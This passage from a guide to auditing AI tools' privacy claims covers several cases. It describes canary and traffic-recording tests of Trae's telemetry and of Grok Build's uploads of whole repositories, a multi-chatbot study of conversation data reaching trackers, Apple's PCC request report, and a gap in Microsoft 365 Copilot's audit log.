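Unit 221B examined version 1.0.10282 of the code editor Trae on a Mac. Trae kept contacting ByteDance's servers while nobody was using it. Unit 221B puts the interval at about 30 seconds, though most of the reports in its published timeline are a minute or more apart. It also saw Trae pass the full text of open files between its own components. Those messages weren't evidence of an upload, because they stayed on the computer and a code editor has to pass text to its completion feature. Unit 221B couldn't tell whether the outgoing telemetry contained code, because it was compressed or encrypted.

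In July 2025, the developer segfault22 tested the telemetry switch in Trae, ByteDance's fork of Visual Studio Code. According to segfault22's *Performance and telemetry analysis of Trae IDE, ByteDance's VSCode fork*, Trae kept sending reports after telemetry was turned off, and sent them more often. The reports still included hardware details, persistent identifiers and records of how long the editor was in use. Windows Central's *ByteDance clarifies concerns over Trae, its fork of Microsoft’s Visual Studio Code* reports about 500 calls in seven minutes with telemetry off, and Neowin's *ByteDance's VS Code fork Trae is a resource hog* reports that the amount of data also rose.

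A reader objected that the screen recording showed segfault22 dismissing a message saying the change required a restart. If the setting hadn't taken effect, the test would show nothing about it. segfault22 replied that the result was the same after a restart.

ByteDance's response largely settled that dispute. By July 30, it had changed the text beside the switch to say that the switch controlled only telemetry from the VS Code framework on which Trae is built and did not affect other Trae tools. The switch was therefore built to let other traffic continue, with or without a restart. The recording had shown that the natural reading of the old label was wrong, and ByteDance changed the label rather than the traffic. It also released version 2.0.2 after the report, but the fixes Neowin describes concern memory use.

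Traffic may have risen because the switch triggered extra reports, or because the editor was busier during the second recording. Alternating several runs with the switch on and off would distinguish between these explanations, but nobody appears to have published such a test or an independent retest of a newer version.

Trae now offers a Privacy Mode, under which it still collects some telemetry for basic functions and performance monitoring but none for analytics or product improvement. A recorded telemetry report would no longer refute the promise by itself, because the tester would also have to show what ByteDance used it for. Trae also states that it temporarily uploads project files to build a search index, then deletes the readable code. So code does leave the machine, which Unit 221B could not establish. Users can exclude files with an ignore list. A tester can easily check this by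 putting one canary in an ignored file and another in an ordinary file, letting Trae index the project, and searching the recording for both.

### What blocking a destination tests

A recording can show whether a program sends certain data, but not whether it needs to. Testers can check that by blocking the destination. Claude Code kept working when Chaser Systems blocked its telemetry hosts, which is good evidence that the task didn't require those reports. This test doesn't show whether an opt-out works, and data could still leave through a host that nobody blocked.

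Blocking also changes the traffic a program tries to send. Gemini CLI's attempted telemetry grew to almost twice the size of its requests to the model, probably because it kept retrying, while Copilot's telemetry shrank. Junie stopped producing reports when Pye blocked the host that supplied its telemetry configuration. These runs therefore don't show how much each program normally sends. If a program stores failed uploads, as ZCode did, blocking may only delay them until the block ends.

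Blocking a program's telemetry can also disable its features if the vendor uses the same hosts for both. Chaser Systems noticed no loss of function in the five agents whose telemetry hosts it blocked. Cursor sends telemetry and service traffic through the same hosts, so blocking them would also stop its AI features. Unit 221B's suggested firewall rules for Trae have the same problem because they block every address ending in `trae.ai`, including the one Unit 221B identifies as the core service.

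## A test in full: what Grok Build uploaded

In July 2026, the researcher cereblab recorded the traffic of Grok Build, a coding agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, and found that it uploaded whole repositories (a project's files and their saved history). The analysis is unusually easy to check because cereblab published the commands, the byte counts and hashes of the captured files, and the mistakes in the analysis. xAI is now part of SpaceX and also uses the names SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI.

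### What xAI had said

xAI's guide for companies that deploy Grok Build described what happens to code during a session. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that archives software documentation, has a copy from June 28, about two weeks before the analysis. According to the guide, Grok Build assembles the prompt and file contents on the user's machine and sends them over TLS to xAI's inference proxy, the server that passes requests to the model. Commands run on the user's machine, the response comes back over the same connection, and the program keeps the session history in a local folder. No step involves a separate upload of the project. The guide does list Google's storage address, `storage.googleapis.com`, but only as a backup source for downloading the program.

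In the guide, xAI promised that the inference layer would not keep prompts, code or responses, but only for organizations with zero data retention. So for ordinary users, xAI had left the upload out of its description but had not denied it.

TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* attributes a stronger claim to xAI's marketing: "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session". That sentence is not in the June guide, which contradicts it by describing how file contents go to xAI's proxy. Any agent that uses a remote model would break that promise as soon as it read a file, so testing it would reveal little. A better claim to test is what a reader of the guide would have expected: "With a consumer account, Grok Build 0.2.93 sends xAI no project files except those the agent reads for the task."

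### The setup

cereblab installed version 0.2.93 on a Mac, signed in with a consumer account and sent the program's traffic through the interception proxy mitmproxy. Grok Build accepted the proxy's certificate, so cereblab could read the contents. A script logged the address, size and response code of each request and saved the bodies of those that went to xAI.

Requests to `/v1/responses` carried the conversation with the model, and requests to `/v1/storage` carried uploads. Both went to the same host, so nobody could have told them apart from a list of hosts alone. Text inside the program and in a file it had prepared for upload gives the uploads' final destination as `grok-code-session-traces`, a storage area in Google's cloud.

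cereblab first had Grok Build read a `.env` file with fake passwords. The passwords appeared in full in a 48,070-byte request to the model. They also appeared in an archive of the session, which cereblab copied from a queue folder on the Mac before the program could upload and remove it. Grok Build had to send the model the file, although it could have stripped out the passwords first. The archive is harder to justify, because the model didn't need a second copy to answer the prompt.

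Next, cereblab added a file with its own marker and told the agent to reply "OK" without reading any files. The marker appeared in none of the requests to the model. But cereblab could not yet unpack the repository uploads to `/v1/storage`, so the search did not cover them and could not show that unread files stay on the machine.

### A file the agent never opened

To find out what those uploads contained, cereblab planted a canary in a real project, in a file named `never_read_canary.txt`. The prompt again told the agent to reply "OK" and not to open any files. During the session, Grok Build sent a 152,102-byte request to `/v1/storage`, and the server accepted it, returning code 200.

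The body was a Git bundle, a single file that Git can pack a repository into. cereblab copied the repository out of the captured bundle with the ordinary `git clone` command and got back 47 files and the project's four commits (saved versions). These included the canary, word for word. cereblab repeated the test on an unrelated project with a different canary and recovered that one too, from a bundle of 31,743 bytes.

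These two recordings refute the claim. The task needed no files, yet the intercepted requests contained the canaries, so the files had left the machine. Because the bundles included the history, an upload like this would also contain any password a developer had committed and later deleted.

The instruction not to open files went to the model, which seems to have followed it. A separate part of the program made the upload regardless of what the model did. The test is therefore evidence about ordinary software that xAI's programmers wrote, and doesn't show an AI disobeying its user.

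### 5.10 GiB against 192 KB

cereblab also wanted to know whether the uploads had a size limit, and built test repositories of random data, from 64 MB up to about 12 GB. The uploads grew with the repository. At 64 MB, Grok Build sent a single request. With larger repositories, it split the upload into chunks. On the 12 GB repository, the log shows these totals:

| Channel | Requests | Bytes sent |
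|---|---|---|
| To the model (`/v1/responses`) | 5 | 196,705 (192 KB) |
| To storage (`/v1/storage`), counting only the chunks of about 75 MB | 73 | 5,476,083,317 (5.10 GiB) |

The second total is about 27,800 times the first. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* puts the ratio at about 26,000, which is roughly what you get if you treat 5.10 GiB as 5.1 billion bytes. A GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes, so the higher figure is right.

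The ratio rules out the innocent explanation that Grok Build was only saving copies of files the agent had read. The contents of those files would also have gone to the model, and 192 KB of requests cannot hold 5 GiB of random data. The timing also shows that the upload did not depend on the agent doing any work. After the account used up its free quota, xAI's server refused requests to the model but accepted 76 more uploads.

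The exact figure, however, depends on the conditions of the test. It would have been higher if the repository had been bigger or if cereblab had kept recording until all the chunks were sent. TNW describes it as a comparison with the data the task required, but cereblab did not keep the prompt from that session, so 192 KB measures only what the program sent to the model. Because cereblab did not unpack the chunks, the evidence about contents comes from the two small bundles, while the 12 GB run shows that the uploads could reach gigabytes.

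### The "Improve the model" setting

Before the canary test, cereblab turned off "Improve the model" in the account settings, as a user worried about privacy probably would have. Grok Build uploaded the repository anyway. When the program requested its settings from the server, the reply still included `trace_upload_enabled: true`.

One such recording is enough to show that the setting doesn't stop uploads, but not that it has no effect on them. The 12 GB run at default settings isn't a fair comparison, because it used a different repository and a free account instead of a paid one. Finding a smaller effect would take a control run that differed only in the setting.

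The setting did not stop the uploads because it controls only what xAI does with data after receiving it. cereblab describes it as an opt-out from xAI's use of data to improve its models. xAI could therefore upload a repository with the setting off and still keep its promise, provided it did not train on the code. The Hacker News (2026) makes the same distinction, but slightly overstates the case in saying that xAI exposed only the training control to users. Grok Build also had local settings that affected uploads, although users had to edit a configuration file to use them.

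### Two wrong inferences

cereblab's retracted conclusion that the large uploads had failed came from `nettop`, a Mac tool that shows traffic for each process. It showed less than 1 MB leaving the one process under observation, and cereblab inferred that the program had deleted the archives from the Mac without sending them. The separate uploader was outside the measurement.

In an earlier draft, cereblab took the archives' disappearance from the queue folder as a sign that xAI had received them. But the program also empties the folder when it gives up on an upload. The final analysis relies on recorded requests and the server's replies instead.

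### What the analysis left open

The main thing cereblab did not show is that xAI trained on the code. The recordings cover transmission and the server's acceptance. Even storage was partly an inference from the names in the program, until xAI confirmed it by promising to delete what it had retained. Several other questions also remained open:

- **Access by staff.** Nothing in the traffic could show whether anyone at xAI opened an uploaded repository.
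- **Ignored files.** Developers can tell Git to leave a file out of the history, and many do this with `.env` files. cereblab's fake `.env` was part of the repository, and cereblab did not test an ignored one. The Hacker News says that ignored files which nobody had ever committed stayed out of the bundle. That follows from how Git bundles work, but it offers no protection if the agent reads such a file and its contents go into the session archive.
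- **Realistic passwords.** The fake ones did not look like real access keys, so Grok Build may have had a filter that recognizes common key formats.
- **Other users.** Axios lists as unknown how many people the uploads affected, which versions made them and how long xAI kept the data.

Other users supplied some supporting evidence. In a comment under cereblab's analysis, the developer wetlink reported running a program with the same hash and finding 339 entries for queued repository uploads in its local log. Like cereblab's queue folder, the log shows only that Grok Build queued the uploads, not that it completed them. In one session, the "project" was the user's entire home directory. Willison (2026) relays a similar account in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, from a user who saw SSH keys and a password database being uploaded.

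### Claude Code, Codex and Gemini

cereblab also looked for repository uploads from three competing tools. According to The Hacker News, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent no repository bundle. Gemini sent none while idle, but its run with a realistic task hit a usage quota before finishing, so that result is much weaker. An uploader that starts only when the user gives the agent a task would not show up in an idle test.

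The comparison shows that a coding agent doesn't have to upload the whole repository. But a few clean sessions are too little evidence for Gergely's claim, in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, that the major competitors have "never violated user trust this way". ZCode, another coding tool, also had this kind of mechanism.

### How the uploads stopped

Sources disagree on when cereblab published the report. Hyrax's *Grok Build CLI Uploaded Your Entire Git Repo to xAI* (2026) gives Friday, July 10, while TNW gives Sunday, July 12. The later date is more likely because CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026) also gives Sunday, and Axios places the report on that weekend.

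On Monday, July 13, cereblab ran the same 0.2.93 program six more times and recorded no uploads to storage. The server now returned `disable_codebase_upload: true` and `trace_upload_enabled: false`. Because the program was the same, the remote setting almost certainly stopped the uploads. The developer Peter Dedene saw the same flag on another account, but xAI did not confirm that the change covered everyone or was permanent. According to The Hacker News, the later version 0.2.99 still contained the upload code, so xAI could have turned uploads back on without an update.

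xAI's public guide gave no sign of any of this. As of August 10, xAI's *Enterprise Deployments* described the same six phases as in June and still listed Google's storage address only as a backup download source. With repository uploads off, that description may well have become accurate, but a customer comparing the two versions could not have told that anything had changed.

xAI also responded in public on July 13. It stated that it never retains code or session data for teams with zero data retention, and that other users could run the command `/privacy` to turn retention off and delete what the program had already synced. Musk promised that xAI would delete everything users had uploaded until then. On July 15, xAI published Grok Build's source code and announced that it had turned retention off by default for all users, starting on July 12. That is a separate change from the remote setting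 that stopped the uploads, even though the two came within about a day of each other.

Willison found remnants of the uploader in the published code, including a function that now always returns an error. This doesn't show whether users' installed copies match that code.

cereblab objected to xAI's emphasis on `/privacy`. According to CBINEWS, cereblab argued that the command controls retention, that the server's global switch was what had stopped the uploads, and that xAI should have had them off by default.

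xAI has not explained why Grok Build uploaded whole repositories. Musk wrote that keeping some data helps with debugging, and Gergely replied that Git history and `.env` files are no use for that. The file names in wetlink's log suggest that the program took a snapshot of the project before and after each turn of the conversation. Such pairs would help an engineer reproduce a fault, but they would also make good training data, so they don't settle the question.

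### "This choice was respected"

In its July 15 announcement, xAI wrote, "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." This appears to conflict with the canary test, but whether it does depends on which setting xAI meant, and the sentence doesn't specify one.

| Setting | What it controls | Evidence about uploads |
|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model" | Training | cereblab recorded a repository upload with it off |
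| `/privacy` | Whether xAI keeps coding data | cereblab found that it does not limit what the program sends |
| `disable_codebase_upload` in the local settings file | Repository uploads | wetlink saw no repository uploads queued with it on |
| `trace_upload` and `telemetry` in the same file | Session archives | wetlink's logs showed these uploads disabled |
| Zero data retention | Whether xAI keeps a team's data | None of these testers reported a recording |

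If xAI meant "Improve the model", the statement is false. If it meant the local `disable_codebase_upload` setting, wetlink's test supports the statement. The test was well designed because xAI's server had already paused uploads, so wetlink first used another setting to force them on and make sure the local setting had something to block. However, the evidence comes from the program's own log, and a network recording would have been stronger. Very few users could have chosen to turn off uploads this way anyway. In the installation script and quickstart materials, cereblab found no description of the repository upload, but it did not search all of xAI's documentation.

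wetlink got the settings for session archives wrong at first, reporting that the program ignored them. In fact, environment variables left over on the test machine had overridden the file. After removing them, wetlink found that environment variables take priority over the local file, which takes priority over xAI's remote setting. A user's local choice should therefore survive a change on the server, although an automatic update could alter the order.

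xAI most likely meant retention. In its next sentence, it says that "data retention was enabled by default" for users without zero retention, as if uploading and retaining were the same thing. If so, xAI received the code of people who had opted out but did not keep it. No recording can test whether xAI kept the code. Cereblab reported testing `/privacy` in its July 14 update, but that is also of limited help. The update came after xAI had stopped the repository uploads, so it may not show how the command affected them before.

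Musk's broader assurance that "your privacy settings are always respected" has the same problem. Even if xAI honors every setting as it defines it, the assurance could still mislead someone who had turned off "Improve the model" to keep their code private.

### Whether xAI deleted the data

xAI's announcement was inconsistent about this from the start. It referred to "all retained data deleted" and, a few sentences later, said that it was still deleting the data. cereblab's July 14 update listed the deletion as not yet confirmed complete, and TNW reported that no independent audit had confirmed it.

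xAI added a section on Grok Build to its security FAQ on July 28, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026). As of October 10, that page, SpaceXSI's *Security*, stated that the program keeps no code under zero data retention, explained how other users can turn retention off, and described a screen that asks for permission to retain data. It did not mention the code collected before July 13. No public confirmation of the deletion appears to exist, and users cannot check it themselves.

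Deleting the uploaded data would not undo the exposure. Anyone who used Grok Build before the uploads stopped should replace every password or access key that was in a file the agent read, in a tracked file, or in the repository's history, even if it had been removed from the current version.

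## Testing privacy settings across nine chatbots

cereblab recorded one product, mostly on one account. Oliveira and colleagues, most of them at the research institute IMDEA Networks in Madrid, repeated one test across nine chatbots while varying the device, the subscription and the answer to the cookie banner. They published their first results, on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity, on May 4, 2026, on a project site called LeakyLM. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, a manuscript dated September 16 added Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral.

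### The grid of tests

*6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) gives the most detailed description of the method outside the paper. The researchers ran all the experiments in Spain in May 2026. They tested three cookie choices (ignoring the banner, refusing non-essential cookies and accepting everything), three account types (guest, free and paid), and both shared and unshared conversations. That makes 18 combinations for each web version, or 162 for all nine, although some don't exist because Le Chat, for example, offers no way to refuse non-essential cookies. Any two runs that differ in only one of these choices serve as controls for each other.

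The prompts came from an invented user asking about a medical condition. A health question is realistic, and it makes a leak easy to recognize because there is no other reason for the name of a disease to appear in a request to an advertising company.

The researchers analyzed each combination once because pilot runs had given the same results every time. This keeps a large set of tests manageable, but a single run can miss a tracker that a vendor turns on for only some users. Perplexity's Android app, for instance, uses Wingify, a service for A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product.

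For the web versions, the researchers used Chrome's developer tools, which show requests before the browser encrypts them, so they didn't need an interception proxy. For the apps, they used both dynamic and static analysis. They ran each app on a modified Pixel 3a phone and recorded its traffic (dynamic analysis), and they used a program called Androguard to inspect the app's code without running it (static analysis). Static analysis can reveal a tracking library that stays idle during the test, but it can't show that the library sends anything.

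Static analysis also misses trackers that are loaded by web pages inside an app and appear nowhere in the app's own code. About 71% of the distinct addresses the apps contacted came from WebViews, which are browser windows built into an app. In Grok, the share was 98%.

The Android results cover eight apps. The paper's introduction describes these as the services that offer an Android app, but Gemini has one too. According to MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026), the researchers left Gemini out because they couldn't extract its traffic.

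### Assigning domains to companies

The researchers found 124 third-party domains, which one co-author labeled by hand, and attributed them to 44 organizations. Attribution takes some work because a domain's name may not reveal its owner; `doubleclick.net`, for example, belongs to Google. Existing lists also have gaps. The tracker database WhoTracks.Me doesn't include ShuMei, which DeepSeek contacts from its website, or Fengkong Cloud, which it contacts from its app. Public reports link both to technology that recognizes a device by its combination of features.

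The team classed 34 of the 44 organizations as advertising or tracking services. Eleven appeared on both the web and Android, 15 only on the web and eight only on Android. Another person might have classed a few differently.

A bigger judgment was how to classify advertising services owned by the chatbot's own company. Oliveira and colleagues counted Google's advertising and analytics services as third parties even when Gemini contacted them, and treated Meta and Microsoft the same way. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of 20 chatbots, excluded domains that belong to the chatbot's own platform, so it reports no third parties for Gemini or Meta AI. The finding that all nine services contact at least one advertising or tracking service therefore depends partly on how Oliveira and colleagues classified these domains. Their rule suits a user who wants to know whether chat data reaches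 an advertising business, even one owned by the chatbot's company.

### What came from the conversation

Most tracking data would be the same whatever the user typed. Copilot's Android app sends the phone's advertising ID to the analytics company Adjust, and Claude's sends location coordinates and a device ID to Sift Science, which detects fraud. All of this is personal data, but none of it contains information about a chat. The researchers separated such data from what they call conversation-derived artifacts, which exist only because a conversation took place. These include the conversation's link, identifier and automatically generated title, as well as the prompts and previews of the text.

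Six of the nine web versions and three of the eight Android apps passed such material to third parties. On the web, the results were:

| Material | Web versions | Services | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the conversation | 5 of 9 | ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Le Chat, Perplexity | Nine trackers |
| Title | 3 of 9 | Gemini, Grok, Le Chat | Nine companies or services, including Meta, TikTok and DoubleClick |
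| Identifier, from which the recipient can rebuild the link | 2 of 9 | ChatGPT, Claude | Datadog, which monitors software performance |
| Latest prompt and a screenshot | 1 of 9 | Grok, on shared pages | Meta and TikTok for the prompt, TikTok for the screenshot |

That leaves Copilot, DeepSeek and Meta AI as the three web versions with no such finding. On Android, the most serious case was Perplexity, whose app sent the text guests typed to Wingify.

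A chat's title can reveal almost as much as the user's question. Grok titled a conversation about early signs of Parkinson's "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms". Claude included a user's salary in the title of a chat about a mortgage, but the researchers did not see Claude send titles to anyone.

The titles and links were often sent with something that identifies the user, such as an advertising cookie or a hashed email address. Hashing an address does little to hide it from an advertising company, because the company can hash the addresses it already knows and look for a match.

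### What refusing cookies changed

Rijo reports that 80.8% of the third-party services were still active after the researchers refused non-essential cookies. The researchers probably calculated this figure from the 26 advertising and tracking organizations on the web, since 21 of 26 is 80.8%.

Refusing is more useful than the count of 26 recipients suggests. One of the 26 is OneTrust, which supplies consent banners, and a banner has to load before anyone can refuse. A service can also be active without receiving anything about a conversation. Counting chatbots instead of recipients gives a milder result, since Cornelißen reports that trackers kept collecting data after a refusal at four of the nine.

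The effect varied by service:

- **Grok.** Refusing stopped the tracking of users' own conversations on the web.
- **Claude.** Refusing stopped the traffic to Meta's tracker and Datadog, and the forwarding of events to advertising platforms. But Intercom, the company behind the support chat button, still received the conversation's link and the user's email address.
- **Perplexity.** Datadog received the link and the email address even after a refusal.
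- **Le Chat.** Intercom received the link, title and email address, and users had no way to refuse.

The Android apps show no cookie banner, so accepting the terms of use turns everything on. The researchers found no consistent difference between free and paid accounts, and they did not test company plans.

In its first results, in May, the group reported that Grok sent links and titles to Google Analytics whatever the user chose on the banner, and that free ChatGPT accounts sent it titles. In the September manuscript, refusing on the banner works for Grok, and ChatGPT is not among the services that pass on titles. The vendors may have changed their sites, or the two rounds of tests may have differed.

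Some of the forwarding happens between servers, where a recording of the user's own traffic can't capture it. If a user accepts cookies, Claude's website sends events to a domain that belongs to Anthropic, whose servers forward them to 11 advertising platforms, including Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok. The researchers identified these intended recipients from configuration data that the website gives the browser, but did not observe the deliveries. Grok also uses a relay, which forwards links and titles to Meta and TikTok. An ad blocker that works from a list of known tracking hosts will miss both relays.

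### Repeating one test at home

Anyone with Chrome can repeat a single combination from the grid:

1. Create a new browser profile, so that no earlier cookie choice carries over. Open the Network panel in the developer tools and turn on "Preserve log".
2. Open the chatbot, refuse cookies and ask a harmless question on an unusual subject, such as tuba repair. Leave the conversation open for at least five minutes, because some trackers report only at intervals.
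3. Export the log as a HAR file, which is plain text, and search it for the subject, words from the title and the conversation's identifier from the address bar.
4. Repeat all of this in another new profile, but accept cookies.

The chatbot's own servers will receive all three, so the matches that matter are in requests to other companies. Searching for single words from the title works best, because web addresses replace the spaces between words. To find a hashed email address, the tester can compute the SHA-256 hash of their own address in lowercase and search for that.

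### How a link can expose a whole conversation

Each saved conversation has its own web address. Tracking scripts routinely report the address of the page they run on, so the tracker's operator learns the link. Anyone with the link can read the whole conversation unless the chatbot's server requires the visitor to be signed in as its owner.

Anyone with the link could read a Grok conversation unless the user changed a setting, and Perplexity made conversations public if the user had no account. ChatGPT and Claude showed a conversation only to its owner until the owner shared it. In *LeakyLM*, ndurner therefore objects that the May report was too dramatic, because only Grok and some Perplexity configurations both leaked links and let anyone open them. The objection is right about unshared chats, since a tracker could learn which ChatGPT or Claude conversation a user had open and whose it was,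 but could not use the link to read it.

Sharing a conversation removes that protection. Anyone can open a shared conversation on all nine services without logging in, and nine outside companies had trackers on the sharing pages. On Grok, when the person who opens the link accepts cookies, Meta and TikTok receive the conversation's title and the author's latest question, even if the author had refused cookies.

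Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that the researchers stress they have no evidence that a tracking company read a conversation. The company's systems may store the link as one line in a log that nobody opens.

The researchers planted test links in Grok conversations and waited for visits. Over the following hours and days, the links received 70 visits from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries. This is good evidence that something extracted the links from the conversations, but it doesn't identify the visitors. xAI's own systems or a search engine could have found the links without a tracker, and Perplexity fetched test links in its own conversations even when instructed not to. A further test could plant different links in conversations with cookies accepted and with cookies refused. If only the links in conversations with cookies accepted drew visits, the trackers would be the likely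 route.

### What the consent screens and policies said

Claude's traffic is consistent with its consent screen only if one accepts Anthropic's categories. The screen lists Intercom's cookies as "necessary", which users cannot refuse, so traffic to Intercom after a refusal doesn't contradict it. A user who never opens the support chat might reasonably dispute that Intercom needs to know which conversation is on the screen. Whether Intercom's cookies are "necessary" is a legal question that recording more traffic won't settle.

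The privacy policies are so broad that they are hard to refute. In IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), which covers the first four services, co-author Guillermo Suárez-Tangil says that the policies disclose advertising trackers and data sharing with "business partners". They never clearly state that this includes users' conversations. A recording of a title being sent to TikTok is consistent with such a policy, although few readers would have expected the transfer.

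Bekos and colleagues found a sharper conflict in their larger sample. Several platforms said they did not sell or share user data for targeted advertising, while advertising and analytics trackers on their pages collected material from conversations. As with Trae's Privacy Mode, a recording alone can't refute such a promise, because it doesn't show whether the data was sold or how the recipient used it.

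European law is stricter than the vendors' own wording. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, tracking pixels and lasting identifiers need prior consent. According to Cornelißen, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, holds that the consent rule also applies when a browser script sends the data to a relay. The researchers point to conflicts with these rules but leave it to the authorities to decide whether any vendor broke them.

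### How vendors and authorities responded

The researchers reported their findings to xAI on April 17, 2026, and had received no reply as of the September manuscript. When they checked again on September 10, Grok's links were still public.

Perplexity stopped sending conversation links to Meta on April 3, before the researchers notified the authorities. The researchers suggest that a US class action may have been the reason. Tests in May still recorded data going to Datadog and Wingify. OpenAI added a notice about third-party trackers to its privacy policy on August 15, but this didn't change what ChatGPT sent, and the researchers don't claim to have prompted it. ndurner also notes a class action against OpenAI over the alleged disclosure of queries and chat topics to Meta and Google.

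On April 13, the researchers sent their findings to data protection authorities in the EU and the United Kingdom. Spain's authority, the AEPD, cited the work on May 27 and asked for the subject to go before a plenary meeting of the European Data Protection Board in June. The manuscript doesn't report the outcome of that request. *Investigadores españoles demuestran que ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude y otras IA filtran datos* (del Castillo, 2026) reported on September 28 that European privacy authorities were already analyzing the findings.

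## Reading the vendor's logs and the files left on the device

A network recording covers only the time it was running. Logs and leftover files go further back and can include events that never cross the network, such as an agent opening a file. For example, wetlink found the 339 queued repository uploads by reading Grok Build's log.

### What to look for

| Record | What it can show | What it can leave out |
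|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | Prompts, answers and the commands an agent ran | Anything another part of the program did, such as Grok Build's uploads |
| Permission history | Which actions or websites the user approved | Actions for which the program never asked |
| Exported request report | Requests that went to the vendor's servers | Data that left by other routes |
| Cache or local database | Copies of prompts, files or screenshots on the device | Copies on the vendor's servers |
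| Upload queue | Files the program prepared to send | Whether the server received them |

Vendors rarely list every file their programs write, but a tester can find most of them. On a Mac or Linux machine, running `touch /tmp/start` before a session with the product creates an empty file that records the start time. After the session, `find ~ -type f -newer /tmp/start` lists the files in the home folder changed since then. Running `grep -r CANARY-7K2QX9` on a folder shows which of its files contain that marker from the test project. As with network traffic, this search misses markers in compressed or encrypted files.

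The same search can test whether an app deletes conversations from the device as promised. If a user deletes a conversation in the app and its canary is still in a database on the laptop a day later, the app has not erased the text from the device. This can easily happen because many databases mark a deleted record's space as free without overwriting it. The search covers only the device, so it can't show whether the vendor has deleted the conversation from its servers.

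The operating system keeps records too. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025), a study of the evidence left by simulated criminal activity in the app, lists several that investigators use, including the Windows Registry and event logs. Microsoft's software writes these records, so they are independent evidence about OpenAI's app but not about Microsoft's own AI features.

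### Apple's exportable report

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's devices, includes a log made for ordinary users. Some features run entirely on the device, while others send requests to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple's servers for AI. The device keeps a list of the requests it sends, which the user can export from the "Privacy & Security" settings. Apple used to call this list the Apple Intelligence Report, but as of September 14, 2026, it is called the "Apple Intelligence & PCC Report".

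According to Apple, the report shows requests that PCC processed, including those that started on an Apple Watch. It also includes requests to extensions, which connect features such as Siri to other services, if the user has enabled them. Apple says a feature can also fetch information from a server through a web search or a private database lookup, but doesn't list either among the report's contents. An empty report therefore doesn't mean that nothing left the device.

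The report covers the last 15 minutes by default, or the last seven days if the user chooses. Apple warns that it may be empty if the device has sent no PCC requests since the user changed the duration, so someone who selects seven days only after becoming suspicious about yesterday's request will probably find nothing. On a Mac, the export is a text file named `Apple_Intelligence_Report.json`. According to 9to5Mac, opening the report requires Face ID or Touch ID because it may contain sensitive data. Apple says recent requests may be missing if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled.

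Empty reports are common. Several people at 9to5Mac tried the seven-day setting and all got one, and heise online's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare* found the same problem. Their requests most likely ran on the device, but the reports would also be empty if the log had failed to record anything.

A tester can distinguish between these explanations by making requests that should appear in the log. Apple says Image Playground, its image generator, sends the user's description to PCC. The tester could select the seven-day report, generate five images at known times and export the file. If the file doesn't contain five matching requests, either the log is incomplete or Apple's description of Image Playground is wrong.

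Apple's operating system writes the report, so even one that passes this test is Apple's account of its own product. A home router that logs connections offers a rough outside check. A large upload to Apple with no matching entry in the report would deserve a closer look, although Apple devices also contact Apple for backups, updates and other purposes.

### Testing whether a log is complete

Suppose a vendor claims that its agent's log lists every file the agent reads. A tester can compare the log with a second record that the vendor doesn't control:

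1. Create 40 small files, each with a different name and its own canary.
2. Start monitoring file access. Process Monitor does this on Windows, `fs_usage` on a Mac and `strace` on Linux.
3. Ask the agent to read all 40 files.
4. Export the agent's log and match each file to an entry by name and time.

Suppose the log has 37 entries. What this means depends on the monitor:

| Reads according to the monitor | Entries in the agent's log | Likely explanation |
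|---|---|---|
| 40 test files | 37 | The log omitted three reads |
| 37 test files | 37 | The agent skipped three files, and the log is correct |
| 40 test files and 3 others | 40 | The program read three files that nobody asked for and did not log them |

The last row shows why the monitor should cover more than the test folder. A tester who checked only for the 40 expected files would have found nothing wrong with that log.

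The tester has to match file names because totals alone don't show which reads are missing from the log. The 37 entries could cover 36 files and include one duplicate, so four reads would be missing. Or the agent may have opened four files with one command and logged the command once, which is a problem only if the vendor promised one entry per file. The monitor also lists reads by virus scanners and search tools, so the tester has to filter its output by process, keeping only reads by the agent and any helper programs it started.

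If the monitor shows 40 reads by the agent and the log really lacks three of them, the claim is false. The vendor may not have meant to hide anything, since ordinary bugs often lose log entries. The gap also doesn't show that the contents of the three files left the machine. To check that, the tester would search a network recording for the canaries in those files.

Three omissions out of 40 is also a poor estimate of how often the log omits something. The observed rate is 7.5%, but if omissions happen at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 20%. Even zero omissions out of 40 would be consistent with an omission rate of up to about 7%.

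Omissions tend to have a cause, so it is more useful to look for what the missing reads have in common. If all three files were PDFs, the tester could repeat the test with 20 PDFs and 20 text files. If the log then omitted all the PDFs but none of the text files, users would know they can't rely on it to show when the product reads a PDF.

### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's documents, and the company's administrators rely on Microsoft's audit log to see which ones it used. In 2025, that log omitted some of Copilot's file accesses, and the security researcher Zack Korman reported the problem to Microsoft. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft rated the problem "important" and fixed it on August 17, 2025, but reportedly chose not to notify customers.

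That decision matters because fixing future logging does not by itself repair old records. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) notes that the decision left organizations unaware that their logs were incomplete. A company that investigated a leak from that period could have cleared an employee because the log showed no access to the file.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) identifies the missing detail as the name of the file in the audit event. If so, an administrator would have noticed the problem by matching file names but might have missed it by only counting events. The rest of the log would not have helped much. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft designed the log to hold metadata rather than prompts or responses, which administrators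 have to collect through a separate tool.

### Why an admission counts for more than silence
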